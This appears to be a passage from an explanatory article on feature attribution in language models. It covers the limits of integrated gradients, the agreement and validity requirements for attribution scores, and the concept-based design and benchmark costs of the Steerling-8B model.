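The contract leaves other disputes open because its five entries do not include the baseline or the replacement for a removed word. In the example classifier, switching from zero vectors to a slightly negating mask token moved the score for "good" from 0 to −2 without changing any of the entries. A user should therefore add the exact intervention, such as "the change in the logit when a mask token replaces this word and the others stay". Nguyen also acknowledges that the contract does not help users choose which question to ask. The experiments used only integrated gradients and short answers.

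### Models trained to support attribution

A score meant to predict the effect of an intervention can be wrong because the prediction is inaccurate or because the intervention produces an input the model never learned to handle. Madsen and colleagues, who built the language model Steerling-8B at Guide Labs, turn these into two requirements. "Agreement" means that the change predicted from the scores is within a set tolerance of the measured change. "Validity" means that the model's training included that kind of intervention.

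Training can ensure validity, as Steerling-8B's training on masked text does for masking whole tokens. Agreement between the scores and the effects of deletion is harder to achieve because words interact. In "not good film", deleting "not" alone raises the logit by 4 and deleting "good" alone raises it by 2, but deleting both raises it by only 2, not 6. If each word has one score and the two scores are added to predict the effect of deleting both, at least one of the three predictions will be off by 1.33 or more, whatever the scores are. Training could remove this error only by making the classifier add up a separate contribution from each word, and such a classifier could not handle negation.

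For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues define a token's input score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, but they compute it with integrated gradients from the mask. The two values can differ, as they do for "good" in "not good film" with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients also runs the model on blends of mask and word embeddings, although the model was trained only on unblended ones. Masking each token and measuring the change in the logit would avoid both problems. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, so they do not show how well the input scores predict the effect of masking.

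Steerling-8B's concepts address the limits of highlighting more fully. Before producing a token, the model represents its internal state as a sum of contributions from concepts, plus a remainder. The last layer is linear, so each concept's contribution to the logit can be calculated exactly. A concept can be a style, such as sarcasm or a formal tone, that belongs to no single word. A user would learn more about why a review got its label from the contribution of "sarcasm" than from a highlight on "wonderful".

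A score per concept would not show which words combined to activate the concept, so the interaction between words would still be hidden. The concept's name may also leave out some of what the concept represents. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. They state that their guarantee covers specific attribution questions and does not make the whole model understandable.

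Training required labels from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Madsen and colleagues report a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept component made up about 4% of its parameters, compared with 89% in a version with a 10-million-parameter backbone. The design is therefore much easier to justify for a large language model than for a small, single-purpose classifier.
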